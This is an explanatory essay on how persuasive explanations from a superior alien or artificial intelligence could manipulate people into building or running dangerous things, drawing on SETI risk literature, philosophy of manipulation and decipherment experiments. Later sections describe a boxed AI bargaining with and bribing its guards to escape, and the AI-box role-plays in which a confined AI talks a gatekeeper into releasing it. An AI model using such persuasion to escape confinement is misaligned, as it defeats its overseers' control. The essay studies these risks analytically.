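# Persuasive explanations from a superior intelligence as a means of manipulation

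## How can an explanation be dangerous if no code is run?

A message from an extraterrestrial civilization or AI system far more capable than any human might contain a design for something useful and reasons for building it. Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which listens for artificial signals from other stars, have argued about the dangers of such a message for more than twenty years, and novelists have for longer. Most of the argument concerns computer programs hidden in the signal, but people could also read the reasons, be persuaded by them, and do something disastrous without running any code.

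Suppose a radio telescope picks up a message, and astronomers work out its language. The message contains drawings of a device that produces cheap energy and twenty pages explaining why the device is safe. A government appoints a committee of physicists and engineers to review it. To avoid any risk from software, they print everything and read it in a room without computers. After some months, they mistakenly recommend building the device.

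The sender is the mind that wrote the message, and the recipient is the committee or anyone else who reads the message and can act on it. The drawings are a design, meaning instructions for making something, whether a power plant, a molecule or a computer. The twenty pages are the rationale, meaning the text on what the design does, why it works and why the recipient should build it.

### Three routes to harm

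A message from a superior intelligence could do harm through execution, construction or persuasion. A computer could execute the message if part of it is a program. People could build a design from the message and find that it does something other than what they expected. Or the message's rationale could convince people to make a bad choice.

Running code from a message is the danger that has had the most attention, and the one specialists dispute most. Richard Carrigan of Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, argued in papers of the early 2000s that SETI signals might need decontaminating. According to Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, programmers objected that computers keep data apart from programs and that nobody can write a virus for a programming language they have never seen. The SETI League published a reply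 to Carrigan that called the fears unfounded. Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student with the SETI group at Berkeley, said in io9's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* that the group's search software never executes or decodes what it receives. He allowed that a sender who knew that software very well might overflow a memory buffer and get code to run, though such a sender would have easier targets, such as billions of cell phones.

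Carrigan proposed studying the message on an isolated computer, which protects against execution but not against the other two routes. The astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned describe the extreme case in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018). Their example is a practice message from a 2017 decoding contest, a string of 1,902,341 bits that forms a black-and-white picture. Once people see that it is a picture, they can print it and study it away from any machine, and any harm it then does must come from its meaning. Twenty pages of plain text take up roughly half a million bits, so a message as long as the contest message could hold the committee's rationale nearly four times over.

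A committee that wants to run no code has to confine itself to plain text and simple pictures. Hippke and Learned point out that TeX, the system mathematicians use to typeset formulas, is a full programming language, and that a compressed message has to come with decompression instructions, which are also code.

Persuasion does most of its damage by getting people to build things. Few people would pay for a power plant that works on an unknown principle unless they thought they had a good reason, and the explanation gives them one. Persuasion can also get people to run code. People who trust the sender can take the program out of quarantine, and a program written for a computer that nobody on Earth owns will not run until somebody builds or emulates that computer. Turchin uses the word "bait" for the part of a hostile message that gives people a reason to build or emulate it.

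A message could cause harm without giving people anything to build or run. Hippke and Learned imagine a one-sentence message announcing that the sun will explode tomorrow, which could cause panic whether or not it was true. People can also build something terrible without any persuasion from the sender. In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), as summarized by io9, scientists decode part of a signal as the mathematical description of an object, make two strange substances from it, and learn that one of them can cause an atomic blast at a distant place.

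### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or choices by communicating with them, honestly or not. Manipulation means influencing people by misleading them or by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. Philosophers, including Todd in *Manipulation* (2013), usually contrast manipulation with coercion and with "rational persuasion", which works by giving people reasons. They agree much less on how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and also cites several philosophers who think no definition will ever cover all the cases. The definition used here is close to Joel Rudinow's from 1978, in which manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target.

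The trickery accounts of manipulation fit best when a message contains a rationale. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", and knows that they are bad. This is a problem for the committee because a well-disguised bad reason looks exactly like an explanation, with premises, steps and a conclusion that the reader can follow.

The crudest way to mislead someone with an explanation is to lie. For example, a superior intelligence might write on page nine that a device shuts itself down when it overheats, when it does not. But anyone able to test that claim may catch the lie.

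A sender can avoid this by misleading with true statements. The twenty pages might correctly report that the device gives off no radiation, that it has run for a thousand years on the sender's world and that nobody there has died of it, while leaving out that the sender's world has no oxygen in its air. A committee that checked each sentence for accuracy would find no errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accurate information can still manipulate through the choice of what to present, and mentions evidence that patients more readily accept an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, though these are the same operation. On Robert Noggle's account, which the entry also covers, beliefs should be true, but attention has a separate standard, and people fall short of it when they attend too much to something that matters less for their choice.

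Appeals to emotion are harder to classify. The entry notes that graphic pictures of what smoking does to people are not obviously manipulative, even for viewers who learn nothing new from them. On Noggle's account, it depends on whether the emotion suits the situation. If the rationale dwells on people who die each winter for want of heating, the committee may well feel pity, and the pity is appropriate because such people exist. But if the same pages make a five-year trial feel like cruelty, when a five-year delay would do little harm compared with the risk, the committee is acting on a feeling that the facts do not support, even though the text contains no lies.

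Honest persuasion can also lead to a bad choice. A sender might believe its rationale, having tested the device for centuries at home, but be mistaken about Earth. Or it might be right about all the facts but want something that humans would not want on reflection, such as a much warmer planet. On Mills's definition, the mistaken sender does not manipulate anyone, because it does not know that its reasons are bad. Others, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the reasons are objectively bad, whatever the influencer thinks of them, and on that view the mistaken sender could count as manipulative. Mills's usage seems better, since "manipulation" would otherwise cover every sincere mistake that anyone passes on.

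The harm can be the same whether the sender is hostile or sincere but mistaken, but the distinction affects which defences work. Carrigan, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), advised understanding the motives behind a message before reading too much of it. This does not help against a mistaken sender whose motives are good. It is also difficult to do with a hostile sender because, as Carrigan himself noted, a message can easily be so large that its underlying intent does not show.

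Some senders may have no humanlike intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out many versions of a web page and keeps whichever makes people buy more. It could easily end up with tricks that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about what to call this. Michael Klenk proposes that manipulation is influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any real reasons. This definition is useful for alien and artificial senders because it can be applied without settling what the sender consciously means to do. A text that was kept because it gets agreement, whether or not it is true, would count as manipulation.

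### A letter and a conversation

The committee is reading something like a letter. Time reported that the earliest possible answer to a three-minute radio message beamed from Earth into deep space was 48,000 years away. Over such distances, a sender has to fix the whole text before knowing anything about its readers. It cannot notice which argument failed, respond to a new doubt, find out which committee member has a sick child, or ask for a small favour and then a larger one. Hippke and Learned's best-known scenario, in which an alien AI talks its guards into releasing it, needs all of this, and they state as an assumption that the researchers converse with the AI. AI-box experiments also need this back-and-forth. In these role-plays, one person plays a confined AI and tries by text alone to get another person to release it.

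Much of what philosophers classify as pressure is also unavailable in a single letter, because nagging, sulking and guilt trips require a relationship, or at least a second message. A letter can threaten its readers, but it mostly has to rely on misleading them or stirring their emotions.

Readers of a written explanation have time to compare its pages, think it over, and show it to their most hostile colleague. But they can't cross-examine the sender, so if the text is vague about where the waste heat goes, a lying sender never has to improvise an answer. The vagueness might be an evasion, or the sender might have thought the point too obvious to spell out, or the translators might have made a mistake.

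That last possibility is a serious one for interstellar messages, because an argument about safety is harder to convey than a picture of a machine. The sender would have to teach its readers a language rich enough for words like "unless" and "probably" before it could persuade them of anything subtle. Cooper (2026) notes in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* that some researchers doubt humans could decipher a complex message from an unknown culture at all. An AI system on Earth does not have this problem, because it writes in the reader's own language. It can also reply within seconds, so its text is one-way only if people choose to make it so, for instance by accepting a single document and sending no questions back.

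*All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell, 2021) contrasts the static message of most SETI stories, such as the pictures on the Voyager spacecraft's Golden Record, with a message made up of computer programs. A sufficiently capable program running on Earth could explain things and answer questions immediately on behalf of a sender thousands of light-years away. The recipient could then have a conversation, but only by running the code. Refusing to run any code therefore protects against viruses and also limits a distant sender to what the message already contains.

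### Designs beyond the reader's science

The less recipients can work out for themselves, the more they depend on the rationale. If the device were a better gas turbine, the engineers could ignore the twenty-page rationale and calculate the turbine's behaviour from physics they already know. If the device relies on physics that nobody on Earth has discovered, they can build it from the drawings but can't derive what it will do. A trial could show them how it behaves under the trial's conditions, but any belief they hold about its safety beyond those conditions rests on the rationale.

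Hippke and Learned ask whether, if a cure for cancer came as blueprints for nanobots (machines on the scale of molecules), people should build and release them without understanding how they work. Most readers will feel that the answer is no. But if the message includes a clear, step-by-step explanation of how the nanobots work, the question no longer seems to apply, because people feel that they understand. They still have only the sender's account, which may or may not be correct.

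Siemion told io9 that he doubts humanity would ever blindly follow blueprints from another civilization, because human cultures build trust in small steps over decades and centuries, and with aliens it might take thousands of years. This is a good objection to any story in which people rush to build whatever the signal describes. It is weaker against the committee, whose members would not think they were acting blindly, because they read the argument carefully and it convinced them.

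Taking small steps might not protect the recipients either. In Cooper's retelling of the horror film *Species* (1995), a transmission brings instructions for making limitless fuel, which suggests that the senders mean well. It also brings a blueprint for alien DNA and directions for combining it with human DNA, and the resulting creature goes on a killing spree. The film is fiction, but it is natural to infer good intentions from a useful gift. The inference is poor because a gift that works shows that the sender is competent, and a hostile sender would be competent too.

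### Early versions of the idea

*A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC television serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot, appeared a year after the first radio search for alien signals. Its scientists receive instructions for building an advanced computer. The British government builds it, and the computer then issues instructions for making a living creature, Andromeda. One scientist, John Fleming, suspects that the aim is to subjugate humanity, but Andromeda has helped to shoot down a hostile missile and developed an enzyme that heals injured cells, and the government wants more. In Turchin's reading, greed for the technology overcomes the early suspicion. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a program received from space. In Turchin's summary, it promises its owner new opportunities, fools him, copies itself by the million, destroys its hosts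 and uses their planet to transmit itself to the next victims. In both stories the harm comes through running code, and it can't start until someone wants what the machine offers.

Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985) is nearer to the committee's case, since the message contains plans for a machine and no artificial mind. As Black Gate's *The Dream of the Numinous* (2021) retells it, delegates from many nations debate the plans in Paris. A Soviet delegate fears a Trojan Horse or a Doomsday Machine. An Indian delegate answers that the senders are so far ahead that humans could not threaten them, and a Chinese delegate suggests that anyone who finds the machine frightening could build it somewhere like the Moon. The Los Angeles Times' *CONTACT by Carl Sagan* remarks that people build history's most expensive machine without knowing what it is supposed to do. It turns out to be a harmless means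 of transport. Because the plans don't explain the machine's purpose, the delegates make up their own rationale, mostly by guessing what the senders want. The Indian delegate's argument is reasonable, but it rules out only a sender who attacks from fear. Building on the Moon is the only suggestion in that debate that doesn't depend on guessing the senders' motive correctly, though it would help only if the machine's effects stayed there.

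## How would an explanation work in a hostile alien message?

The senders in *Contact* never explain what their machine is for, so the people who build it have to guess. A hostile sender would have good reason to supply an explanation. Turchin gives the most detailed account of how it might do so. He tried to describe one workable attack, reasoning that a single hole is enough to show that a system is insecure. His attack relies on a computer program and uses an explanation as bait.

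### The five parts of Turchin's message

The message consists of a beacon, a language lesson, bait, a blueprint for a simple computer and a program to run on it. The beacon could be a star that the senders have surrounded with artificial structures. It carries almost no information, but astronomers thousands, or perhaps hundreds of millions, of light-years away could see that it isn't natural and would point their telescopes at it. They would then find a much weaker radio source nearby that repeats a long string of ones and zeros. At 100 bits a second, the rate Turchin suggests, they could record a few gigabits in a year.

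The language lesson starts with pictures. Eyes evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth, and from this Turchin infers that any species able to build a radio receiver can probably make sense of a flat image. The senders show a photograph of a transistor next to a symbol for it, then do the same for capacitors and resistors, which anyone with a radio telescope should recognise. With these symbols they can draw the circuit of a very simple computer. The recipients can simulate it on an ordinary computer and run the program there, so they don't need to build it.

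Turchin calls the program the only indispensable part of the message. The rest identifies it as a program, describes the hardware it needs and gives recipients reasons to run it. If recipients have resolved to run no code, the program is just a long number to them, and only the bait, the reasons for running it, can still affect them.

Turchin thinks films could teach recipients the richer language that the bait needs, though he admits it's debatable how well anyone would understand the films. Persuasion therefore depends most on the weakest part of the language lesson.

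### The four baits

Turchin describes four baits and calls each a "con". In the humanitarian aid con, the senders say openly that the program is an AI but lie about its goals, presenting it as a gift that will solve all of humanity's medical and energy problems. This bait appeals to the wish to relieve suffering, so people may fall for it out of their best motives.

The absolute power con offers a recipient power over all the others. It appeals to ambition, but it can also work on people who have none, because a government that doesn't want to dominate its neighbours may still fear that one of them will accept the offer. The unknown threat con uses fear. The senders warn of an enemy civilization and invite humanity to join a "Galactic Alliance", which turns out to require building an installation from blueprints in the message. The galactic internet con uses curiosity. The senders describe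 vast databases that recipients can reach only by building a more powerful receiver, which includes computers.

An earlier version of the article, Turchin's *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, has a different fourth bait. The senders explain that exchanging messages takes fewer resources than any other way of exploring the universe, and they ask recipients to create an AI that will study the Earth and send back the results. This request for help would appeal to scientists who like the idea of colleagues on other worlds.

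The baits differ in how much they pressure the reader to act quickly. A committee can spend thirty years considering an invitation to join a network and lose little. If the committee believes that an enemy is coming, or that a rival is already building the machine, careful checking itself starts to look dangerous. The offer of a cure falls in between, since people die while the committee deliberates.

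Turchin admits that any of these claims could be true, and that cosmic altruists might offer humanity a gift. An honest sender with a real cure would begin its message in much the same way as a hostile one.

### Attacks that need no program

Turchin also gives an example that doesn't involve code. A message might include instructions to "quickly shrink 10 kg of plutonium" to obtain a new source of energy. Physicists today know that compressing plutonium quickly is how a bomb works, so they would expect a local disaster, though in Turchin's example the disaster is planetary. Physicists in 1935, before anyone had discovered nuclear fission, would have had no reason to be suspicious. A civilization might send such a message to get rid of competitors.

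Turchin thinks this sort of message is less probable than one with a program, because a civilization that destroys its own planet can't pass the message on. But in his earlier version of the threat bait, the senders avoid this problem by asking recipients to rebroadcast the message, like a chain letter, before they switch on a particle accelerator for an experiment. Turchin also quotes a message that Moravec imagined, whose readers learn only that they must broadcast it in ten thousand directions with ten million watts of power, "or else". Neither message needs a computer, since each could spread by persuading its readers to copy it.

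Turchin's ranking may still be right, because an AI that has taken over a planet could put most of the planet's energy into transmitting, while frightened humans would probably transmit only the minimum. But his stated reason doesn't adequately support it, because he assumes that only programs can get themselves copied.

The earlier version also discusses a case close to that of the committee that only reads. Turchin writes that some attacks may need no computer, only a person who can understand a message that would "set his mind on fire". He says that nobody can yet imagine such a message, and offers analogies instead. If the Bible appeared in a country that had never heard of it, some people there would become believers. Or suppose someone today could send nineteenth-century scientists a few pages that explained relativity, the transistor and the principle of the atomic bomb, and then added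 that Germany caused all the ills of the twentieth century, a claim Turchin calls only partly true.

The last example, which assumes the sender knows about Germany, is the most useful because it shows how an explanation could earn trust it doesn't deserve. The scientists could build a transistor and find that it works. They couldn't check the claim about Germany, but they might well believe it because the same author had been right about everything else.

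### Carrigan's point about size

Carrigan worried more about programs than arguments, but his remark that a message's size can hide its intent applies to both. In his 2006 paper, which Centauri Dreams quotes, he noted that sending large amounts of information is already cheap. He estimated that everything a person learns through the end of graduate school would fit into 1 to 10 gigabytes, compared with about 1 gigabyte for a desktop computer's operating system and about 25 billion gigabytes for all the world's information plus a profile and the DNA of every living person.

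Carrigan assumed a radio link of about 100,000 bits a second. Leech accepted that figure in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, the reply to Carrigan published by the SETI League, but rejected nearly everything else. At that speed, ten gigabytes would arrive in a little over nine days. If it were all plain text, a person reading eight hours a day would need nearly forty years to finish it.

If a committee divided the pages among a few hundred people, each would see only a fragment, and an intention that is clear from the whole plan might not be visible in any one part. Page 40,000 might specify a valve and page 900,000 a gas, each harmless by itself, and only someone who had read both would notice the danger when the gas reaches the valve.

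A large design also makes the committee depend more on the rationale. If a ten-gigabyte design comes with a twenty-page explanation, the explanation is the only part that every member will read, and members will judge the rest largely by it. Carrigan suggested, half-jokingly, that people might have to follow Odysseus's example with the Sirens, putting wax in the programmers' ears and tying the chief astronomer to the receiving tower before she could listen.

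### Can anyone decontaminate a message?

Hippke and Learned argue that no one can be certain of making a complex alien message safe. In their main scenario, the senders begin by declaring themselves friends and say that they have attached a galactic library, an AI that will quickly learn the reader's language and answer questions. The message then gives instructions for running the AI. A small group inside a government keeps the message secret and builds a computer to run the AI in a box on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs in case something goes wrong.

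The AI then offers something valuable, such as a cure for cancer, in exchange for something small, such as 10% more computing power. Hippke and Learned think that accepting would seem rational, and that once people have started to trade there is no clear point at which to stop. The AI could also bargain privately with a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer. If news of it leaked, a cult might form around its promises, and eventually a majority of the public might want it free.

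People talk to the AI only because the opening sentences, or their own curiosity about them, led the group to build a computer on the Moon, so one-way text has some influence even here. But the group makes all its concessions during conversation, and the argument that the AI must eventually escape assumes that the conversation continues. Hippke and Learned reason that if the AI has some chance of escaping in any given period, it will get out sooner or later. If the chance is *p* each year, the probability that the AI is still confined after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. With a 1% chance each year, the AI has about a 40% chance of escaping within fifty years.

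This is correct as long as *p* stays the same and the experiment never ends. But the guards could use the bombs after a year, or the chance could fall quickly as they learn the AI's habits, and then the total might stay small forever. The calculation applies even less well to printed pages, because their text is fixed, whereas an AI can make a guard a better offer the next night. A physicist who has studied twenty pages for a year and rejected them will probably reject them again the next year. The risk grows mainly when new people read the pages.

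Hippke and Learned also claim only that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty, and few things can be done with certainty. They limit the claim to messages more complex than plain text or easily printed images, because the technical risks of those messages are impossible to assess in advance. For humanity's own transmissions, they advise sending no code and consider a plain-text encyclopedia, with images and music in a simple format, adequate. They judge the overall risk from an incoming message to be very small and strongly encourage people to read it, though they allow that someone who wanted to take no risk would have to destroy a complex one.

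Hippke and Learned do not establish whether plain text is dangerous. They mention that a long text could demoralize a culture, and that historians have debated whether the Bible destroyed the Roman Empire. A commenter on the Centauri Dreams article argued that friendly senders would understand the recipients' dilemma and keep their messages simple. That seems right, and it makes a simple message somewhat reassuring about hidden programs. It is less reassuring about persuasion, because plain text does not hinder a sender who relies on argument.

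### The selection argument

Turchin argues that hostile messages would be common among alien messages, because people are likely to find signals from the senders who transmit most. If hostile messages were rare enough, nobody would need to worry about them, even if one could work.

Turchin calls a civilization "infected" if it has run a hostile program and now spends its resources on sending copies to others. Earth spends less than a million dollars on deliberate messages to the stars, which he estimates is about one hundred-millionth of its resources. He expects more advanced uninfected civilizations to spend a similar share. An infected civilization would put most of its available energy into transmitting, much as an organism puts a large part of its energy into reproduction. Turchin uses a ratio of ten million to one between the two shares, which assumes that an infected civilization spends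 only a tenth of its resources on transmitting.

If there are *H* healthy civilizations and *I* infected ones, and each infected one sends *r* times as many signals as a healthy one, the hostile share of all signals is *rI* / (*rI* + *H*). With ten million healthy civilizations, one infected one and *r* equal to ten million, half of all signals would be hostile, so the first signal astronomers find would be as likely to be hostile as friendly.

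The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends almost entirely on *r*, which is estimated from the spending of one young civilization, our own. Turchin's earlier version put the ratio at one million. If healthy civilizations send more messages as they grow richer, and spend one part in ten thousand on them, the ratio falls to a thousand and the hostile share to about one in ten thousand. The average also hides variation among healthy civilizations. If one of the ten million is so eager to share its encyclopedia that it transmits as much as the infected one does, the hostile share drops from a half to a third. Selection favours whoever transmits the most, and civilizations with missionary or philanthropic motives might transmit a great deal.

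Turchin's answer would be that the infection spreads. One attack is enough to start it, and each victim becomes a new transmitter. If civilizations are typically 100 million light-years apart and the first arose five billion years ago, there has been time for about fifty rounds of copying. But this requires several other things to be true:

- An AI capable of taking over a planet has to fit into a message.
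- Physical travel between the stars has to be much slower than light, or the senders would simply come in person.
- New civilizations have to appear often enough for the signal to find victims, who are vulnerable for perhaps only a few decades between building radio telescopes and building their own AI.
- Most of those young civilizations have to die out before they become powerful, since otherwise powerful neighbours would fill the space in which the signal travels.

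Turchin concludes that such combinations of conditions are not very probable and that the risk may be considered minor, although the stakes include human extinction. He also notes that strong selection should have filled the sky with powerful signals from many sources, but astronomers see none. In the earlier version, he said that humanity is probably alone in the visible universe. The even odds therefore apply only to what a signal would be like if one arrived.

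Selection could also make a message more persuasive. If many versions have been circulating, the ones whose bait worked on more species have left more copies. The bait that reaches Earth might then be very good at getting strangers to build things, even if nobody designed it to be. This process resembles the algorithm that keeps whichever web page sells the most, and the result would count as manipulation on Klenk's definition. The plutonium message isn't refined this way, because the readers it convinces don't pass it on.

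### What SETI researchers say in reply

According to Turchin, most people in SETI dismiss the risks of listening. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, told him privately that he was aware of the risks but did not consider them serious. Shostak (2018) gave his reasons in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, replying to Hippke and Learned.

One objection is that aliens would have little to gain. Shostak compares a threatening message to modern humans threatening Neanderthals with nuclear war unless they wash our cars. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone would blackmail Earth for goods or services. The objection is weaker if the sender is one of Turchin's infected civilizations, which want the planet as a transmitter, or if it wants to remove a future rival. Hippke and Learned note that sending a message takes fewer resources than sending a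 fleet of battleships.

Shostak also shares the programmers' objection to Carrigan, and adds that aliens more than 80 light-years away wouldn't know that humans have computers. This is true but irrelevant to a text that people read. He also points out that today's SETI receivers average incoming signals over seconds or minutes, which would destroy any message. But that protects people only until astronomers detect an artificial signal. They would then quickly turn better instruments on it, and even Leech, who is skeptical of the hacker theory, assumes that they would record every bit.

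Shostak's last reason is that a real alien message would probably be as hard to understand as a digital television signal would have been for the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. This reason applies to explanations as much as to code. He concedes that a gift of knowledge could do harm if people understood it. A physicist given answers a thousand years ahead of her work might lose her job and her sense of purpose, and a society with nothing left to discover might stagnate.

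Against this, the physicist Alexander Panov has suggested that most civilizations become more humane as they develop. Turchin answers that one exception would be enough, and that a civilization whose members cooperate can still harm outsiders, just as a fox's cells cooperate while the fox hunts mice. Turchin also reports that a researcher named Penny accepts that listening may be dangerous but sees no reason to stop, since nobody can work out how likely the danger is.

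Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer who led the 2026 revision of SETI's rules for handling a detection, told Cooper that the concern is legitimate. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett (2026) is more measured than Hippke and Learned and does not want people to leave messages unread. He thinks the more immediate dangers come from Earth, where people might misread a harmless message or act on a wrong translation.

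### Could a sender who has never met humans persuade them?

Leech argues against the alien computer virus on the grounds that the sender would not know how our computers work. He estimated that a blind attempt to take control of a single program, using a common kind of flaw, would succeed about once in 10¹⁷ tries. That estimate leaves out the further difficulty of guessing what instructions the computer understands. Carrigan's *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) mentions the argument that the peculiarities of Earth's computers form an "impenetrable firewall". A distant sender knows no more about human minds than about human computers, so one might expect the peculiarities of human minds to form a firewall too.

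The protection is weaker here because readers try to correct errors. A slightly wrong instruction makes a processor fail, but astronomers will spend years working out what a slightly garbled sentence was supposed to mean. The sender can also make some safe guesses about its readers. They have built a radio telescope and searched for messages, so they are curious. They use energy and would probably like more of it, and they can presumably die. The four baits depend on little more than these traits, so they might appeal to almost any species that could receive them.

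A sender with many targets can also succeed even if it fails with most of them. Turchin compares it to a con man who is content to rob one person in a hundred. If the sender doesn't care which planets fall for its message, it doesn't need to understand humans in particular. This makes the attack more worthwhile for the sender but less alarming for any one recipient, since most recipients would not be fooled.

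Turchin also argues that a superior mind can manipulate creatures that don't understand it. He tells of a student who studied bees in a Moscow botanical garden, where a guard who always wore a green jersey kept throwing him out. The student trained the bees to attack a green board, and the next time the guard came, they attacked him. The bees had no idea what the student wanted. But he was there with them and could repeat the training until it worked, which a sender thousands of light-years away can't do.

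Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about superhuman AI, took up a similar question in his short story "That Alien Message" (2008). In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second, in a pattern that carries about four million bits. More messages follow at ten-year intervals. From these messages, humanity works out the physics of the senders' universe and concludes that its own universe is a simulation running on their computers. The senders are slow and not very bright. Humans study their psychology, persuade them to grant internet access and finally build machines in their world. This takes humanity half a billion years, but only three days pass for the senders. The humans in the story stand for an AI, while the aliens stand for us.

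The story makes a good case that a clever mind with time to think can learn far more from scanty evidence than most people expect. It is less relevant to a sender that can't observe its readers. Yudkowsky's humans receive a great deal of information about the aliens before trying to persuade them, and the persuasion takes place in conversation. Turchin places his senders more than a thousand light-years away, where they can't yet know that humans exist. Such a sender could reason about what technological species tend to have in common, but however intelligent it was, it couldn't work out what a particular committee finds reassuring. The story fits an AI on Earth much better, because such an AI could study any number of human readers.

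Several experiments have tested whether people can decipher a message from a stranger. *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes one in which Busch wrote a message of about 75,000 bits without pictures and Reddick tried to read it. She noticed that two strings appeared far more often than the others and in almost equal numbers, and guessed that they were opening and closing brackets. She then worked out the equals sign, whole numbers and arithmetic, mostly with pencil and paper. The step from mathematics to physics was the hardest. She read the whole message, which ended with a description of the Sun and its planets, in about twelve hours.

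Heller (2017), in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, tried the same thing on the public. In April 2016 he posted the picture message that Hippke and Learned later used as their example, with questions about the imaginary senders' height, lifespan and home. The first solutions arrived the next day. By early June he had received 66 correct solutions, about half of them reached without help from online discussions. Two of the people who solved it were still at school.

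These results favour the sender, but in both tests the author and the readers were humans who had learned the same mathematics and physics. Heller says that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth.

A Sign in Space, an art project directed by Daniela DePaulis, went much less smoothly. In May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that an online community of 5,000 people extracted the message from the raw radio data in only ten days. Decoding it took until June 2024, when an American father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, found the solution. The extracted image looked like a star map. According to Ken's account in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, published by DePaulis, he treated the image as the starting position of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed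 rule. After 6,625 steps, the dots formed diagrams of five amino acids for a single frame.

The year that decoding took in this exercise probably overstates the difficulty, because a sender who wanted people to build something probably wouldn't hide the instructions in one frame out of thousands. But even after the diagrams appeared, nobody could tell whether they were a greeting, a recipe or a warning, and clearer encoding wouldn't solve that problem. DePaulis announced the solution by asking what it meant, and ESA left open whether the imaginary message was "a recipe for destruction" or a peaceful one.

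None of these three messages tried to persuade its readers. Busch and Reddick end by asking how much data a reader would need to understand more complicated ideas, and a safety argument is more complicated than the mass of the Sun. Readers got furthest with numbers, physics and chemistry, which suggests that a technical rationale might be understood where an appeal to pity would not. The sender could still use that rationale to mislead. Without a word for "safe", it could make something look safe by sending a table of temperatures and energy outputs that omits the row showing the danger.

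Some ideas may also be untranslatable. Cappelen and Dever (2024) discuss this possibility for AI systems in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, and much of their argument would apply to aliens. Translation matches a sentence in one language with a sentence in another that has the same content. If a mind sorts the world into categories that humans lack, there may be no human sentence to match. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI that keeps improving its maps until they mix distance, time and politics in ways no person can follow.

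They allow that communication could still succeed. People might find a concept of their own that plays a similar role, as "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses, or they might learn the alien concept by joining in its use. But a similar concept wouldn't match exactly, and learning by joining in would be difficult with a sender who can't correct anyone's mistakes. These problems make it harder for an alien to persuade people of something specific, but they don't make the message safe. Suppose the senders have a single word that means "harmless to anything with the senders' chemistry". The nearest human word might well be "harmless", and the committee would then read a false sentence that the senders never wrote.

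### When the translation does the persuading

A committee in 2026 would give the message to an AI system, and Garrett warns that the result might be fluent, coherent and wrong. Machine-learning systems are already good at finding structure in unfamiliar radio signals, he says, but that does not imply they can work out what the structure means. A system that has learned only from human language, mathematics and images may read familiar ideas into data that do not contain them, so its apparent success might come from its training rather than from the message.

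Garrett's main worry is that people will mistake a confident false reading for a true one. Interpreting the message could also make it more persuasive. A distant sender doesn't know which reassurances humans look for, how they lay out a safety report or which objections their engineers raise. A system trained on human writing has learned all of this. If it fills the gaps in a damaged or ambiguous text with the most plausible continuation, it may turn a few uncertain symbols into twenty pages that address the committee's concerns one by one. The rationale would then be persuasive partly because of our own work, even if the sender knew nothing about us.

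The committee could make this worse while trying to be careful. If it runs ten different AI systems and adopts the reading that makes the most sense to humans, it may be choosing the one with the most human material in it. Garrett adds that a genuine message may allow more than one coherent interpretation. People could test any claims a reading makes about nature, though that might take years.

Yudkowsky's story contains a quicker test of a reading. His scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows of a 256-row message and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224. They distrust any complicated theory fitted to the whole message at once. A committee could do the same by holding back part of the text from its AI systems. A reading that was mostly invention would predict the hidden part badly, so the test should catch gross errors in grammar, arithmetic or physics.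 It would be much less useful for checking the one sentence about whether the device is harmless, because a system could get that sentence wrong and still predict nearly all the rest.

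## What have the AI-box role-plays shown?

In 2002, six years before he published "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky twice played a confined AI and, using only typed text, persuaded another person to let him out. Others have since repeated the game. It is a conversation rather than a letter, but it does test whether words alone can persuade someone who has resolved to resist.

### The dispute behind the first games

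In *AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (2002) presented the dispute as a conversation he expected readers to recognise. Someone suggests keeping an AI in sealed hardware, able to communicate only with its programmers through a single channel, until they are sure it is safe to release. A critic answers that an AI smarter than any human would simply talk them into releasing it. The proposer can't see how, because "I can always just say no". The critic then offers to play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, and to pay $10 if the proposer still hasn't let him out.

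In March 2002, Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper, the person who decides whether to release the AI, and let it out. David McFadzean knew this, but he thought one release proved nothing and could not imagine what even a superhuman AI could say to persuade him. He played for $20 in July and also let the AI out. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), Yudkowsky added that McFadzean's game had taken about four hours. The rules require the gatekeeper to listen for only two hours, but the AI can continue for as long as the gatekeeper stays.

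When Michael Wiik, another member of the list, asked what such games could prove, Yudkowsky said he wanted to disprove something people kept telling him, that nothing could convince them if they didn't want to be convinced. His own belief, that a superhuman mind could take over a human one through a text-only terminal, is a much stronger claim, and no game between two humans tests it directly.

### The rules

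Russell and McFadzean had agreed only to secrecy and a minimum time. After their games, Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol. Under it, the players communicate only by text. A single gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI and must do so knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but can't offer real money or make real threats. The only real stake is the sum the AI player pays if the AI stays in.

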